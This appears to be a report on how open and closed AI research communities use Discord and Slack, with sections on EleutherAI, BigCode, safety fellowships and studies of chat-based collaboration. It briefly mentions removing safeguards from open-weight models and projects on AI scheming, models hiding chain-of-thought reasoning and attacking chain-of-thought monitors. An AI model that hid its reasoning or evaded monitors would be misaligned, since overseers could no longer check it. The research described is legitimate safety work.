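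Even a very open server needs privacy for handling harassment complaints. Discussing a complaint in public would expose the person who made it and accuse another member before anybody had checked the facts. EleutherAI kept its few private channels partly for this sort of work. LAION's *Gender Equality Plan Declaration* (2026) commits the association to measures against gender-based violence, which would also require a confidential way to report it. Closing a research channel helps less, because a harasser can send direct messages instead. Mozilla's festival, MozFest, cited members' greater control over unwanted direct messages as one reason for moving its community from Slack to Discord.

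Companies that take part in a project have confidential information to protect, and they involve their lawyers. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow signed a research agreement before they launched BigCode, and everyone who joined had to understand the project's rules on intellectual property. BigScience had no legal entity. According to Akiki and colleagues, this made it easier for people with jobs in industry to take part without much oversight from their employers, but harder for companies whose legal departments had a strong say. An employee who has joined informally may be happy to give advice in a guest channel but reluctant to do so where a competitor or their own manager can read it.

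BigCode also kept some of its data private. Its organizers gathered 102 terabytes of material from GitHub and published 6.4 terabytes of processed, permissively licensed code. Only the project's stewards could open the original collection, which they kept partly to trace where code came from. The group also labeled examples of private information in the code to learn how to remove it. Members could hardly discuss those examples in public without spreading the private information.

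Hughes and colleagues add that the law on such collections was still evolving, in both fair use and European data protection. If a group argued in public about whether a dataset was legal, a rights holder could read its doubts. Keeping the discussion private protects the group only partly, because a court can order people to hand over private messages.

These reasons explain why a group would keep something fairly narrow private, such as a complaint, a negotiation or a set of files, but not why it would close its whole workspace. A group more likely does that because managing strangers takes work. Scotti, in *How to structure open science collaborations online*, believes research on public Discord servers can be very fast, but finds that management problems often outweigh the benefits. An open invitation brings in volunteers with different backgrounds, skills and time zones, and somebody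 has to find each of them something useful to do. BigCode's entry requirements look like an attempt to do some of that sorting before people join.

### Are community norms enough for dual-use information?

Dual-use information can help people do harm as well as good. For example, developers need to know about a method for removing the safeguards from a downloaded model, but anyone planning to misuse the model could use it too. Phang and colleagues recognized that working in public could spread such information. They could not scrutinize everyday messages as they did major releases, so they relied on community norms to keep discussion responsible.

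There are good practical reasons to treat releases and chat messages differently. A release is a single event, so a group can postpone it while members debate it. Messages arrive all day, and nearly all of them are harmless. Requiring a moderator to approve each one would end the quick exchanges that make chat useful.

But the policy fits poorly with EleutherAI's view of how dangerous knowledge spreads. The group had blamed almost all the harm from GPT-3's release on the news that scaling worked, which one chat message could convey. If a member found an inexpensive change that made models far more capable, announcing it in a channel could do more damage than releasing the weights, with much less scrutiny beforehand.

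Norms also work best on regular members, who need them least because they have a reputation to protect and know what the others would disapprove of. A newcomer may not know, and a lurker with bad intentions can read everything without posting. Deleting a careless message does not help with those who have already read it. Phang and colleagues describe no case in which a member held something back, nor any rule about what to keep off the server, so it is hard to judge how well the norms worked. Nobody appears to have traced a serious harm to EleutherAI's chat, but that is weak evidence that the norms worked, since a person who misused an idea would have no reason to say where they had read it.

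Suppose a member discovers that an hour of further training removes a new safeguard for open-weight models. If they post the method in a public channel, dozens of people can check the result and suggest repairs, but anyone who has downloaded a protected model can also use it to remove the safeguard. The member could instead check the result with three or four others in a private channel, warn developers who are about to release models with the same safeguard, and publish afterward. Apache's projects handle security problems similarly, on private mailing lists. EleutherAI could do this and remain public by default, but it would need somebody to decide in advance which findings belong in the private channel, and a way for members to ask before they post.

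Closing the whole workspace would be a poor way to prevent misuse. BigCode checked applicants for research experience and available time, which don't show what a person intends, and it could not have counted on 675 participants to keep a secret. Its organizers knew that code-writing models might help people produce malware. Like EleutherAI, they addressed the danger mainly at release, in their case with a license that forbids such uses. The license gives the developers grounds to object, but it will not stop someone willing to violate it.

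### What a group loses by closing

Outsiders can correct errors only in work they can see. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE held four competitions in linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. One was for the fastest program to perform QR factorization, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two simpler ones. The winning entry ran 107 times faster than the baseline. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), this speed prompted an outside audit of the five best entries. The organizers had tried each program on 22 test cases, then timed and checked it on 12 more. The auditors tested a wider range of inputs allowed by the rules, because a program that passes all 34 tests can still fail on other valid inputs.

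Such audits matter more now that entrants use AI. One participant reported making over 1,500 submissions in two weeks with a coding agent, and came twelfth out of 183. With so many attempts, some programs may succeed by fitting the tests rather than solving the task. The speaker in the MLSys conference talk *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code* said that open benchmarks and community feedback had helped make the evaluation of AI-written GPU code more robust.

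However, an auditor needs the programs and test results, but not the chat. A group that argues in private and then publishes everything it made would keep most of this benefit. An open channel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake in time, as the error in GPT-NeoX-20B's code showed. But private discussion does prevent outsiders from correcting mistakes early, when an expert could save the group a month of work on a bad idea.

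A closed group also misses people who would have joined on their own. Phang and colleagues report that many of EleutherAI's members belonged to no project but still answered questions and made suggestions. BigScience had to seek out contributors. Its organizers looked for grassroots groups, national libraries and universities in different parts of the world, and explained to each where its expertise would fit. Most of those they approached agreed to a video call. The contributors whose locations Akiki and colleagues could identify lived in 38 countries. A public Discord server is open to librarians too, but they would first have to hear about it and then guess that a channel full of programmers could use their help.

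Private channels caused more trouble inside BigScience. In a survey at the end of the project, participants rated communication within working groups highly and communication between them much lower. Some who joined late found it hard to orient themselves because there were so many groups and channels. Only 24 of more than 1,200 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these complaints were. Still, guests who could see only their own group's channels had few ways to find out what other groups were doing.

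When work is private, the record of how a group reached its decisions is the hardest thing to replace. BigScience tried to work by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone affected before moving on. When deadlines made this difficult, Akiki and colleagues write, Hugging Face often solved the problem by committing its own resources, and they doubt the project would have achieved as much otherwise. An outsider reading the shared documents could have seen what the groups produced without learning when Hugging Face had stepped in. At BigCode, a steering committee broke ties as a last resort, and the project's governance card explains many of its choices about data, privacy and licensing. The card gives more detail than most open servers publish, but the organizers wrote it themselves and chose what to explain.

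Marin's public issues are better evidence, since people write them while the work is going on and others can comment. They still leave out whatever people decide in direct messages or on calls. An outsider may also struggle to find when a group made a decision in public chat. Phang and colleagues admit that EleutherAI's general channels could be chaotic, with several overlapping conversations.

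## What do AI safety programs and topic groups use Slack for?

AI safety training programs pair beginners with working researchers for a few months. Much of their contact is on Slack, where only participants can read it. Topic groups also use Slack, but they have no cohort or end date, and many let anyone join.

### How a program workspace works

In a typical program, staff invite everyone in a cohort to one Slack workspace. Each project or mentor gets a channel, where the team posts results and asks for help. In the general channels, staff announce deadlines and answer practical questions, and participants find out what other teams are doing. Alumni may keep their access, so people can also use the workspace to hear about jobs and find collaborators. Outsiders can't see these conversations, so the best public evidence is what programs tell applicants and what participants write in feedback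 forms.

Fellows at MATS, a full-time fellowship held mainly in Berkeley and London, can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact on Slack. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest program so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A year earlier, it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors.

Mentors describe different uses of Slack in their notes to applicants in MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Two mentors who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers' intentions, typically answer questions within a day. They expect to discuss experiment design and results in writing between weekly meetings, and a fellow who is stuck can message them to arrange a call. The mentors of a project on physical defenses against engineered pathogens answer quick questions within the working day but prefer to give detailed feedback as comments in a Google document.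 Another biosecurity mentor offers feedback on ideas by Slack or email but will not debug code.

One mentor in the MATS summer program found daily Slack updates "very useful", although replies to questions could take up to two days. The mentor also went through each fellow's research log at a weekly meeting. Daily posts leave a dated record of the project even when nobody answers, and they can help the mentor notice that a project is going wrong before the next meeting.

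According to MATS, fellows share an office, meals and housing, and research managers check in regularly and help with stalled projects, so fellows don't depend on Slack for everything. About three-quarters continue into a 6-to-12-month extension, which they can spend in Berkeley, in London or working remotely. Those who work remotely presumably rely on Slack much more than they did during the summer.

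### Programs with no office

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is entirely remote. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a three-month program for people who can spare 5 to 20 hours a week. In spring 2026, SPAR listed 137 projects. The previous round had 80 projects and 309 mentees, according to Kairos, which runs SPAR. If the spring teams were about the same size, at almost four mentees per project, that round would have had around 500 mentees.

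Many people in SPAR's workspace will never work together, and its rules reflect this. An older version of SPAR's guide for mentees asks them to be kind and to avoid irrelevant messages, advertisements and excessive self-promotion. The corresponding guide for mentors lets them choose where to talk to their team, such as Slack, Discord, Signal or WhatsApp. A mentee might therefore read announcements in SPAR's workspace but discuss research with their team in a Signal group that SPAR's staff can't see. To keep projects on course, SPAR also expects teams to meet weekly and use some system to track tasks.

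AI Safety Camp now runs online too. Its eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, had 27 projects, according to *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, an event calendar entry from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. Participants worked 10 hours a week and joined weekly meetings. Project leads review the applications and choose their own teams, so whoever admits a newcomer will also have to answer that newcomer's messages.

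| | MATS | SPAR | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mainly Berkeley and London | Remote | Online |
| Recent size | 120 fellows and 100 mentors (summer 2026) | 137 projects (spring 2026) | 27 projects (January to April 2026) |
| Usual commitment | 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks | 5 to 20 hours a week for three months | 10 hours a week for three months |

Online programs are far cheaper to run. AI Safety Camp sought up to $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition, including the organizers' salaries. MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 program, so stipends for seven fellows over 12 weeks would cost about as much. MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel and computing. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it invited people to lead projects for 2026.

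At an early AI Safety Camp near Prague, teams prepared remotely and then worked together in person for ten days. In feedback that AI Safety Camp collected from 21 participants, one praised Slack as a good way to get in touch early. Two others had trouble because the organizers had spread information between Slack and email, and one of them wanted a single place to look. Another suggested regular progress reports, perhaps using Geekbot, a bot that prompts people on Slack for updates.

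The participants rated the ten days together 4.48 out of 5 on average and the remote preparation 3.33. They complained more about vague research questions, teammates who dropped out and the difficulty of doing mathematics over the internet than about Slack, so Slack was probably not the main reason for the difference. Several wanted more structure, such as small compulsory deadlines or regular calls, which somebody has to organize because a chat channel doesn't provide them.

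### Topic workspaces, and which of them lasted

Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group that builds websites for people in AI safety, maintains *Communities*, a directory on AISafety.com that lists each community with an activity rating from "very active" to "inactive". Most of the ratings in this table come from a copy of the directory from May 2, 2026.

| Community | Main use | How to enter | State in 2026 |
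|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Slack | General discussion, jobs, local groups | Public link | Very active |
| Alignment Studies Slack | Studying a course list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Unclear | Unclear |
| ASAP (Slack) | Progress reports from people preparing for AI safety work | Public link at first | Probably inactive |
| Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack | Help with software, project discussion | Public link | Still inviting users in June |
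| Mech Interp Discord | Small interpretability projects, reading groups | Public link | Very active |
| AED's Discord server | Volunteer projects | Public link | Active |
| Rob Miles's Discord server | Discussing AI safety and the website AISafety.info | No restriction listed | Very active |

AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, started the AI Alignment Slack. It has channels for general topics, particular research areas and local groups. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* puts its membership in the "thousands" and calls it the largest real-time community in AI safety. Many employers and programs have advertised in its #opportunities channel, according to a page of links that Linsefors maintains. A newcomer can use the Slack to find a job or a study partner without belonging to any research project.

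The AI Safety Accountability Programme (ASAP) was a much smaller experiment. Its founder had spent the summer of 2022 at a machine-learning bootcamp in Berkeley, among people who cared about AI safety, and wanted to recreate some of that motivation online. Members would post an update every couple of weeks on what they had read, built or applied for. They voted 14 to 6 to stay on Slack rather than move to Discord, even though Slack limited free access to old messages.

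The group faded, and its founder later judged the experiment mostly unsuccessful. One reason was that the founder had designed the workspace from the top down instead of letting it develop around what members wanted. The other was that members had no specific shared focus. They had promised to report to one another, but each was working on something different, so their updates were of little practical use to each other.

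Members of the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack share a tool, TransformerLens. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained model. TransformerLens is a library that lets researchers inspect and change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Neel Nanda created the library because he was frustrated with the public tools available to independent researchers. The maintainers list the tuned lens paper among the research that involved TransformerLens.

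The TransformerLens maintainers tell users to report bugs and ask questions about the software in GitHub issues, after checking whether someone has already answered them. People who never join the Slack can therefore still find answers to software problems. The maintainers recommend Slack for "higher bandwidth discussions", such as whether the library should support an important new use, and invite people to share their projects there. Open-source developers divided their conversations between IRC and mailing lists in a similar way.

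*SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), a library for working with sparse autoencoders, directs users to the same workspace for support. New users of either library therefore have a practical reason to join, even if they know nobody there.

The Mech Interp Discord began because many people who wanted to work on interpretability could not get into AI Safety Camp. According to *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 46 applicants picked a project on how language models search for solutions as their first choice, far more than one team could use. The founder thought many interpretability projects needed only basic computer science skills and a willingness to learn, so people without a place at the camp could organize their own projects.

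EleutherAI's much larger server already had interpretability channels. But people involved in the new server said that EleutherAI's was better for keeping up with the field than for running small projects, and that it discouraged beginners' questions. They would consider their own server a success if it produced some projects that wouldn't otherwise have happened, even if the teams behind them then left for private Slack workspaces. So an open server can be useful mainly as a place where people meet before working in private.

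The other two Discord servers in the table help volunteers produce material for the public. AED's server has hosted monthly calls where people propose projects and recruit helpers, and the results include the directory itself. Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and his server connects viewers with people who write and develop AISafety.info, a website that explains the subject.

### Finding a community through a directory

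AED keeps a directory that helps newcomers find groups like these. It began as a shared document that volunteers could edit. Early on, plex, one of AED's organizers, counted 49 online communities and 12 student groups. By May 2026 the directory had more than 180 entries, but these include local groups, forums and co-working spaces as well as chat communities.

At least ten of these communities used only Slack, and more than two dozen used only Discord. AED marked just two of the ten Slack workspaces as invitation-only. If an organizer posts an invitation link on a public page, a Slack workspace is almost as easy to join as a Discord server. However, the Discord server Cyborgism, where members discuss using AI tools to speed up alignment research, is invitation-only.

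Robertson, who maintains AISafety.com, reported more than 100 local in-person communities when AED added a map of them, while AISafety.info's *Join a community* gives a figure of about 60. Neither figure is clearly dated, and the lower one may simply be older.

Directories also need regular updates. A reader of AED's original announcement found that its Discord link had expired, and another community's link broke every month. Linsefors describes her list as "sporadically maintained" and last updated it in December 2024. The activity ratings in AED's directory are useful because an outsider usually can't tell whether a Slack workspace is active before joining.

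### What an invitation buys

Limiting membership mainly protects mentors' time. In summer 2026, MATS had 1.2 fellows for every mentor, though some mentors worked in groups and shared fellows. A researcher can reasonably promise a reply within a day to a handful of people, but not to everyone on EleutherAI's server, which already had more than 22,000 members when the Mech Interp Discord began. A program can also encourage beginners to ask questions because it limits how many it admits.

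Some experts will still give time to an open group if it asks for little. Mechanistic Interpretability Website's *Reading Group* describes a weekly meeting that invites each paper's authors to take part. Discussing their own paper for an hour is a much smaller commitment than exchanging messages about someone else's experiment for three months.

Participants in a closed workspace also know roughly who is reading. SPAR's spring projects included one on extracting information about a model's use from a chip's radio signals or power consumption, and one on how a country might sabotage another's AI development. A mentor might well want to check early findings on such subjects with a few people before showing them to strangers. But SPAR publishes each project's title, mentor and summary, so outsiders can learn what a team is working on even though they can't read its messages.

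A small audience may make people more candid, since a beginner can ask a basic question without thousands of people seeing it. But in a program, that audience can include people with influence over a member's career. MATS bases admission to its extension partly on the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow may hesitate to tell that mentor about a wasted week. On a public server, someone using a handle can admit the same mistake to strangers who have no such influence. Phang and colleagues found people on EleutherAI's public server unusually willing to share failures, which is another reason to doubt that privacy always makes researchers more open.

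### What it costs

Teams in separate workspaces can easily work on the same problem without knowing it. Several projects in 2026 were about chain of thought, the written reasoning that researchers hope to check for signs of bad behavior. SPAR's spring round had one project on why some models' reasoning becomes hard to read, one on how models might hide their reasoning, and one on whether a model that hides it is scheming or just following instructions. That summer, a MATS mentor offered projects on evaluating and attacking chain-of-thought monitoring. Aether, an independent research group with its own Discord server, also focuses on chain of thought.

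If a member of one team finds that a popular test gives misleading results, other teams could waste weeks using it before they hear about the problem. Some people carry news between groups. Two SPAR mentors that spring came from Aether, and the mentor of the project on scheming was affiliated with MATS. Teams with less connected mentors have to wait for a paper or ask around.

People who want to join a closed workspace can have trouble finding one or learning how to get in. In *How can I join EA Slack spaces focused on AI governance?*, a newcomer asks on a public forum whether an active workspace for AI policy exists and how to request access. Anyone who thought they belonged in the Alignment Ecosystem Slack, a workspace for people building the field's organizations, was told to email an organizer. By May 2026, AED had marked it inactive, while BlueDot Impact's invitation-only Slack for participants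 and facilitators of its AI safety courses was very active. The courses bring in new members, so the workspace doesn't depend on word of mouth.

Programs with public applications can also reach people who have no contacts in the field, though applicants still have to be accepted. AI Safety Camp presents this as a strength of its remote format, which brings in participants from outside the usual centers, the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

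What a team learns in a private channel reaches others only if somebody writes it up, so programs set times for teams to share their work. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program and present their work at the end. The summer 2025 program ended with ten short talks and a poster session covering every project. SPAR holds an online Demo Day and says that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints. Between late 2021 and early 2026, MATS supported more than 500 researchers, who co-authored over 160 papers.

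Posters and papers rarely explain why a team abandoned an idea. At the start of the summer 2026 program, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects to one group of fellows, who then had about a week to try some before stating their preferences. In that week, a fellow might discover that a promising project needed data nobody had, or that the effect it was meant to study disappeared in a larger model. Researchers elsewhere would benefit from knowing this, but fellows have no deadline for publishing why they turned a project down.

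## Does real-time chat help or hurt distributed research?

Open servers and closed workspaces both depend on the assumption that people who rarely meet can do research together through text chat. In studies of programmers, chat got many practical questions answered within minutes and helped colleagues follow one another's work, which partly supports this assumption. There is much less evidence on whether chat helps with the harder parts of research, such as thinking of a new idea or designing a good experiment. Nobody appears to have measured the effects of chat on an AI research server.

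### Four claims that somebody could check

Most claims about AI research servers on Discord and Slack come from the people who use them. Phang and colleagues attribute EleutherAI's success largely to working in public, and four of the benefits they describe are specific enough to check.

| Claimed benefit | How it would work | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Help at any hour | Members live all over the world, so somebody is awake to reply | Compare the waits for questions posted at different hours |
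| Overheard work draws in helpers | People reading a channel out of interest notice a problem they can solve | Ask every contributor how they came to join the project |
| Members share failures | The relaxed tone makes a failed experiment less embarrassing | Count the failures in a channel that never reach a paper or blog |
| Ideas quickly become experiments | Readers already know the project, and they take an idea more seriously if somebody is likely to try it | Measure the time from the first mention of an idea to the first test |

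All four claims are plausible, but Phang and colleagues support them with their own experience and give no counts. Enthusiastic members may remember a stranger solving their problem more readily than they remember questions nobody answered. Discord records the time of every message, so a researcher could run some of these checks on EleutherAI's existing message history. Finding a comparison would be harder, since the same people might have worked just as quickly by email.

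*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside evidence from interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that build open language models, including EleutherAI and BigScience. It reports that experts help with technical questions on EleutherAI's server, and that BigScience used Slack to coordinate meetings and discussions across time zones. The interviews confirm how people used chat, but not that it worked better than the alternatives. Linåker and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly chose successful, well-known projects and that the developers may have remembered their collaborations too favorably.

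Real-time chat can help researchers turn an idea into a small experiment in an afternoon, but a training run like GPT-NeoX-20B's needs a plan and a lot of borrowed hardware. A developer at Ai2 said in an interview that his group had to plan collaborations before starting work on a model, because a new partner would change the experiments. Collaborations that began by chance usually went no further than small tests.

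Other recent research on open AI communities has mostly focused on platforms other than chat. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community where people adapt open models for their own use, and describes earlier studies as centered on repositories such as Hugging Face. The best quantitative data on chat therefore come from programmers asking one another for help.

### How often does a question get a usable answer?

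Programmers use chat largely for speed. El Mezouar, da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Use of Chatrooms by Developers*, received 163 survey responses and interviewed 21 developers, who mainly asked questions in chat to get fast replies from experts. Lin, Zagalsky and colleagues (2016), in *Why Developers Are Slacking Off*, collected 104 responses to two surveys about Slack and found that communicating with teammates was by far its most common use. But the respondents had already chosen Slack, and the researchers asked about its benefits, leaving its problems for a later study.

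Chat logs show that questions often go without an accepted answer. Chatterjee, Damevski and colleagues, in *Exploratory Study of Slack Q&A Chats as a Mining Source*, read 400 conversations from Slack communities for four programming languages. Of these, 63 (15.75%) contained no answer, 146 (36.5%) contained an answer but no sign that it had helped, and 191 (47.75%) contained an answer that the asker visibly accepted.

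Slack has no button for accepting an answer, so the researchers looked for thanks, positive emojis and remarks such as "I'll give it a whirl". The true share of usable answers could be higher than 48%, because people whose problem is solved may leave without saying so, or lower, because someone who writes "I'll give it a whirl" has not yet tried the answer.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter*, found a similar problem on Gitter, a chat service for software projects. They separated by hand 749 conversations from eight large communities, and 24% had received no reply. In 30% of those unanswered conversations, the person had asked during a busy discussion about something else. The sample excluded conversations in other languages or with many typos or grammatical mistakes, so the real figure is higher than 24% if people who write poor English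 get fewer replies.

When a reply came, it usually came quickly. In a much larger set of 173,278 conversations, which a program had separated, the first reply took 220 seconds on average, and 80% arrived within 343 seconds. The longest wait was only 21 minutes, which seems too short for several years of chat. The program probably treated slower replies as new conversations, which would leave them out of the average.

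These programmers often asked questions that somebody could answer from memory. On Gitter, 29% of conversations were about how to use software functions. Members of a research channel ask plenty of such questions too, but they also ask why a model behaves strangely, and perhaps nobody knows the answer yet. Even on Gitter, conversations in which people tried several solutions before one worked lasted an hour on average, longer than any other kind.

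Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at whether people developed answers together. In 61.5% of the Slack conversations, participants offered solutions without discussing anyone else's. In the other 38.5%, they added to one another's suggestions or weighed their advantages. A research server needs a good deal of this joint work, which was less common even in channels full of helpful people.

### Untangling a busy channel

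Adjacent messages in a channel often belong to different conversations. *Software-related Slack Chats with Disentangled Conversations* (Chatterjee, Damevski and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a Python channel, with invented names. At 11:56 Harrison asks how to delete line breaks from a Word file. At 12:24 Minna asks which projects would look good in a portfolio. Raul answers Minna at 12:58 and Harrison 47 seconds later. A human reader can easily sort out these four messages, but a busy server may have several discussions going at once.

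To study conversations in bulk, researchers first have to separate them, which they call disentanglement. Chatterjee and colleagues adapted an existing program that compared messages in pairs, using the time between them, whether the same person wrote both, and whether they shared technical words. It also used greetings as signs that a conversation was starting and thanks as signs that it was ending. The researchers separated 500 messages from each channel by hand, and the program learned from these examples which pairs belonged together. It compared each new message with those from roughly the previous 25 minutes. Because some channels were silent for hours, it also compared each message with the last five, however old.

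They then compared its results with other messages they had separated by hand, using the F-measure:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of messages in the program's group that belong to the conversation, and R is the share of the conversation's messages that the program found. If a conversation has ten messages and the program finds eight but wrongly includes two others, P, R and F are all 0.8. The adapted program scored 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the original. Shi and colleagues tested four programs on Gitter, and the best scored from 0.47 to 0.81, depending on the measure. Their reply times depend on that program, but the 24% figure does not, because they read those conversations themselves.

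Research discussions are probably harder for a program to separate into individual conversations, because someone who promises a plot may post it two days and 300 messages later, well outside the program's window. A newcomer catching up on a project has the same difficulty. Threads help if people remember to use them.

Dividing a server into more channels also helps, but people only see the work discussed in channels they read. Phang and colleagues believe that having only a few discussion channels, though chaotic, spread ideas and made members more aware of one another's projects. A software company in another study tried opening a short-lived channel for each feature or bug, to be archived when the work was done. Its staff had already found it hard to know who should join which channel when there were many.

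### Who gets heard

In *Slack Me If You Can!*, Stray, Moe and Noroozi (2019) studied a company where 30 developers, testers and managers worked together from Norway and Poland. They analyzed about 30,000 Slack messages, observed meetings and interviewed staff. Ten people wrote 86% of the messages in the three main channels. Participation was similarly concentrated in GTK+'s IRC meetings, although everyone at this company was paid to take part.

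Language was part of the reason the Norwegians dominated the channels. Some of the Polish developers had trouble writing English, the company's working language, and people sometimes wrote in Norwegian or Polish, which shut out colleagues in the other country. The most active writers included senior staff whose job was to help others, so some imbalance was natural.

Many conversations also took place in private messages. One interviewee guessed that these made up half of all messages, and the Polish staff in particular preferred them. Managers asked people to use the open channels so that others could learn from the answers, but one Norwegian developer admitted to replying faster to direct messages, which gave anyone in a hurry a good reason to ask privately. Stray and colleagues could not read the private messages, so the Poles may have contributed more than appears in the logs. EleutherAI's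 public-by-default rule has the same weakness, since members can still message a helpful person directly.

The claim that help is available at any hour also looks doubtful for people in Asia. The Gitter communities were quietest between 1:00 and 6:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. in China. EleutherAI may do better because it has members in more than 30 countries, but that does not show how many of them are reading the chat at a given hour.

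Some people may avoid chat. El Mezouar and colleagues first advertised their survey in chatrooms, where 3.2% of respondents were women. When they emailed a random sample of GitHub developers, 13.3% of respondents were women. The researchers suggest that women may feel less comfortable in chatrooms, though the two groups could differ in other ways. A chat platform can also be a poor fit for some contributors. Linåker and colleagues report that local leaders in Cohere's research community, which was building a model for 101 languages, preferred a range of services, including WhatsApp.

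The people who talk most are also hard to replace. In three of the eight Gitter communities, conversations centered on one person, and Shi and colleagues warn that such a community could suffer badly if that person left. EleutherAI has more regulars, but departures have slowed its work before.

### Fast replies and interrupted work

The studies of reply times measure how long the person asking had to wait, but not how much answering disrupted the other person's work. A researcher who stops reading a proof to answer three easy questions may save three people an hour each but lose track of the argument. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often it happens and to whom, and in most communities it happens to the same few people.

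In *Bad money drives out good*, the software engineer O'Toole complains that people interrupt one another on Slack far more than they would in person, and that anyone who turns it off seems unavailable to the team. He also blames Slack for a decline in design documents, in which programmers explain a plan before carrying it out. This is one engineer's opinion, and he gives no data. Volunteers can log off more easily than employees, but a volunteer who logs off for a week may find that the others have settled a question in the meantime.

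Chat may also favor the first plausible answer. Stray and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that people may reply faster and with less thought on Slack than by email because they can edit or delete a message after sending it. In a research channel, a quick, confident guess could send others off to run an experiment while the person with a better explanation is asleep or still checking it.

Still, the staff in Norway and Poland considered Slack an improvement. Before Slack, someone with a question might have waited for the next daily meeting. At one such meeting, a developer told the leader there was nothing to add because the answers had arrived on Slack the day before.

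### Do distant teams have fewer new ideas?

The largest study of remote research found that scientists in different cities were less likely to produce work that changed the direction of their field. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analyzed 20 million journal articles published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents. They used a disruption score, which depends on what later papers cite:

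D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If five papers cite the article alone, three cite both and two cite only its references, D is (5 − 3)/10, or 0.2. A positive score suggests that other researchers came to use the article in place of earlier work, while a negative score suggests that it developed that work further. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and a 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

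Among teams in a single city, 28% of papers had a positive score, compared with 22% among teams spread over more than 600 kilometers. Much of this gap came from differences between the teams. After the researchers accounted for field, period, team size, experience and the individual authors, the shares were 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for remote ones. This difference of less than one percentage point is clearly detectable across millions of papers, but not in the few dozen that a group might publish in a year.

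The researchers also collected 89,575 statements of what each author contributed, published in four journals including *Nature* and *Science*. They used these to compare the roles that the same 21,373 scientists took in local and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams but 51% of the time in remote ones. The share who performed experiments hardly changed, at 42% and 43%. This may be because people at a distance find it hard to discuss an idea that nobody can yet put clearly into words. But a team may also invite a distant colleague because it already has an idea and needs somebody to run a particular experiment.

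The most worrying result for newcomers is that remote coauthors were less likely to conceive research together when one was cited far more than the other. The share who did so fell from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations. In local teams it was about 34% regardless of the gap in citations. Lin and colleagues note that local pairs may often be students and their advisers, which would explain part of the difference. Online programs may also leave newcomers out of conceiving the research. In the 2026 Summer of Open AI Research, mentors had drawn up the tasks and expected results before the participants arrived.

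The study measured distance but not chat use, so it cannot distinguish a team that talked on Slack all day from one that exchanged letters in 1965, though it reports that the pattern held across periods. It also left out conference papers, which make up much of AI researchers' published work. Many volunteers have no local team to join, so without a slightly less original project on Discord, they would often have no project to work on.

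Microsoft's move to remote work in 2020 provides better evidence about cause and effect. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2021), Yang, Holtz and colleagues used data on the emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 US employees. They could separate the effects of remote work from those of the pandemic by comparing employees who had worked remotely before the pandemic with those who were sent home because of it. Augustin, in *Research Design Connections*, quotes their main findings that employees' networks became "more static and siloed" and that employees communicated less in real time.

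The study counted instant messages, like email, as asynchronous, according to the trade publication CE Pro. This is reasonable, because people often answer hours later, but it means the shift to more messaging was part of the problem the researchers described. They believed, based on earlier research, that messages made complex information harder to convey, but they did not measure how well anyone understood it.

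A public server might avoid some of this isolation. Anyone on EleutherAI's server can read about projects they aren't involved in, whereas Microsoft's employees could not freely read other teams' messages. The study cannot show whether people would learn much from such reading. It also covered only six months of an emergency, in a company where people had managers and assigned work.

Developers and testers at the company in Norway and Poland started each new development effort by spending one or two weeks in the same place, rather than relying on Slack, and the whole group met every six or twelve months. Slack seems to have worked well for them between these meetings, but most volunteer groups can't afford to meet this way.

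### Which research tasks suit chat

Chat works well when a short message can contain the whole problem, such as an error, a question about a software library or a plot that looks wrong. The evidence for this is fairly good. Two groups of researchers read more than 1,100 conversations on different platforms and found that roughly three-quarters or more got replies. Much of the daily work in an AI project is programming, so the results probably apply to AI research too. Chat also seems to help people keep track of one another's work, though the evidence is mostly self-reported.

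Real-time chat is less suited to choosing the design of an expensive experiment or judging a long argument, because people need to see the whole proposal, think about it and hear from members in other time zones. Using a document or forum post instead is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect, such as tangled conversations, uneven participation and the Microsoft study. Leo Gao's essay on scaling is a good example of an argument that needed to be made outside the server.

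Whether real-time chat helps people develop new ideas may depend on how quickly they can test them. An idea that takes a month to test gains little from a reply within 220 seconds. The "unreal engine" trick, a small but real discovery, came from members of EleutherAI's server watching one another's attempts and trying variations within minutes.

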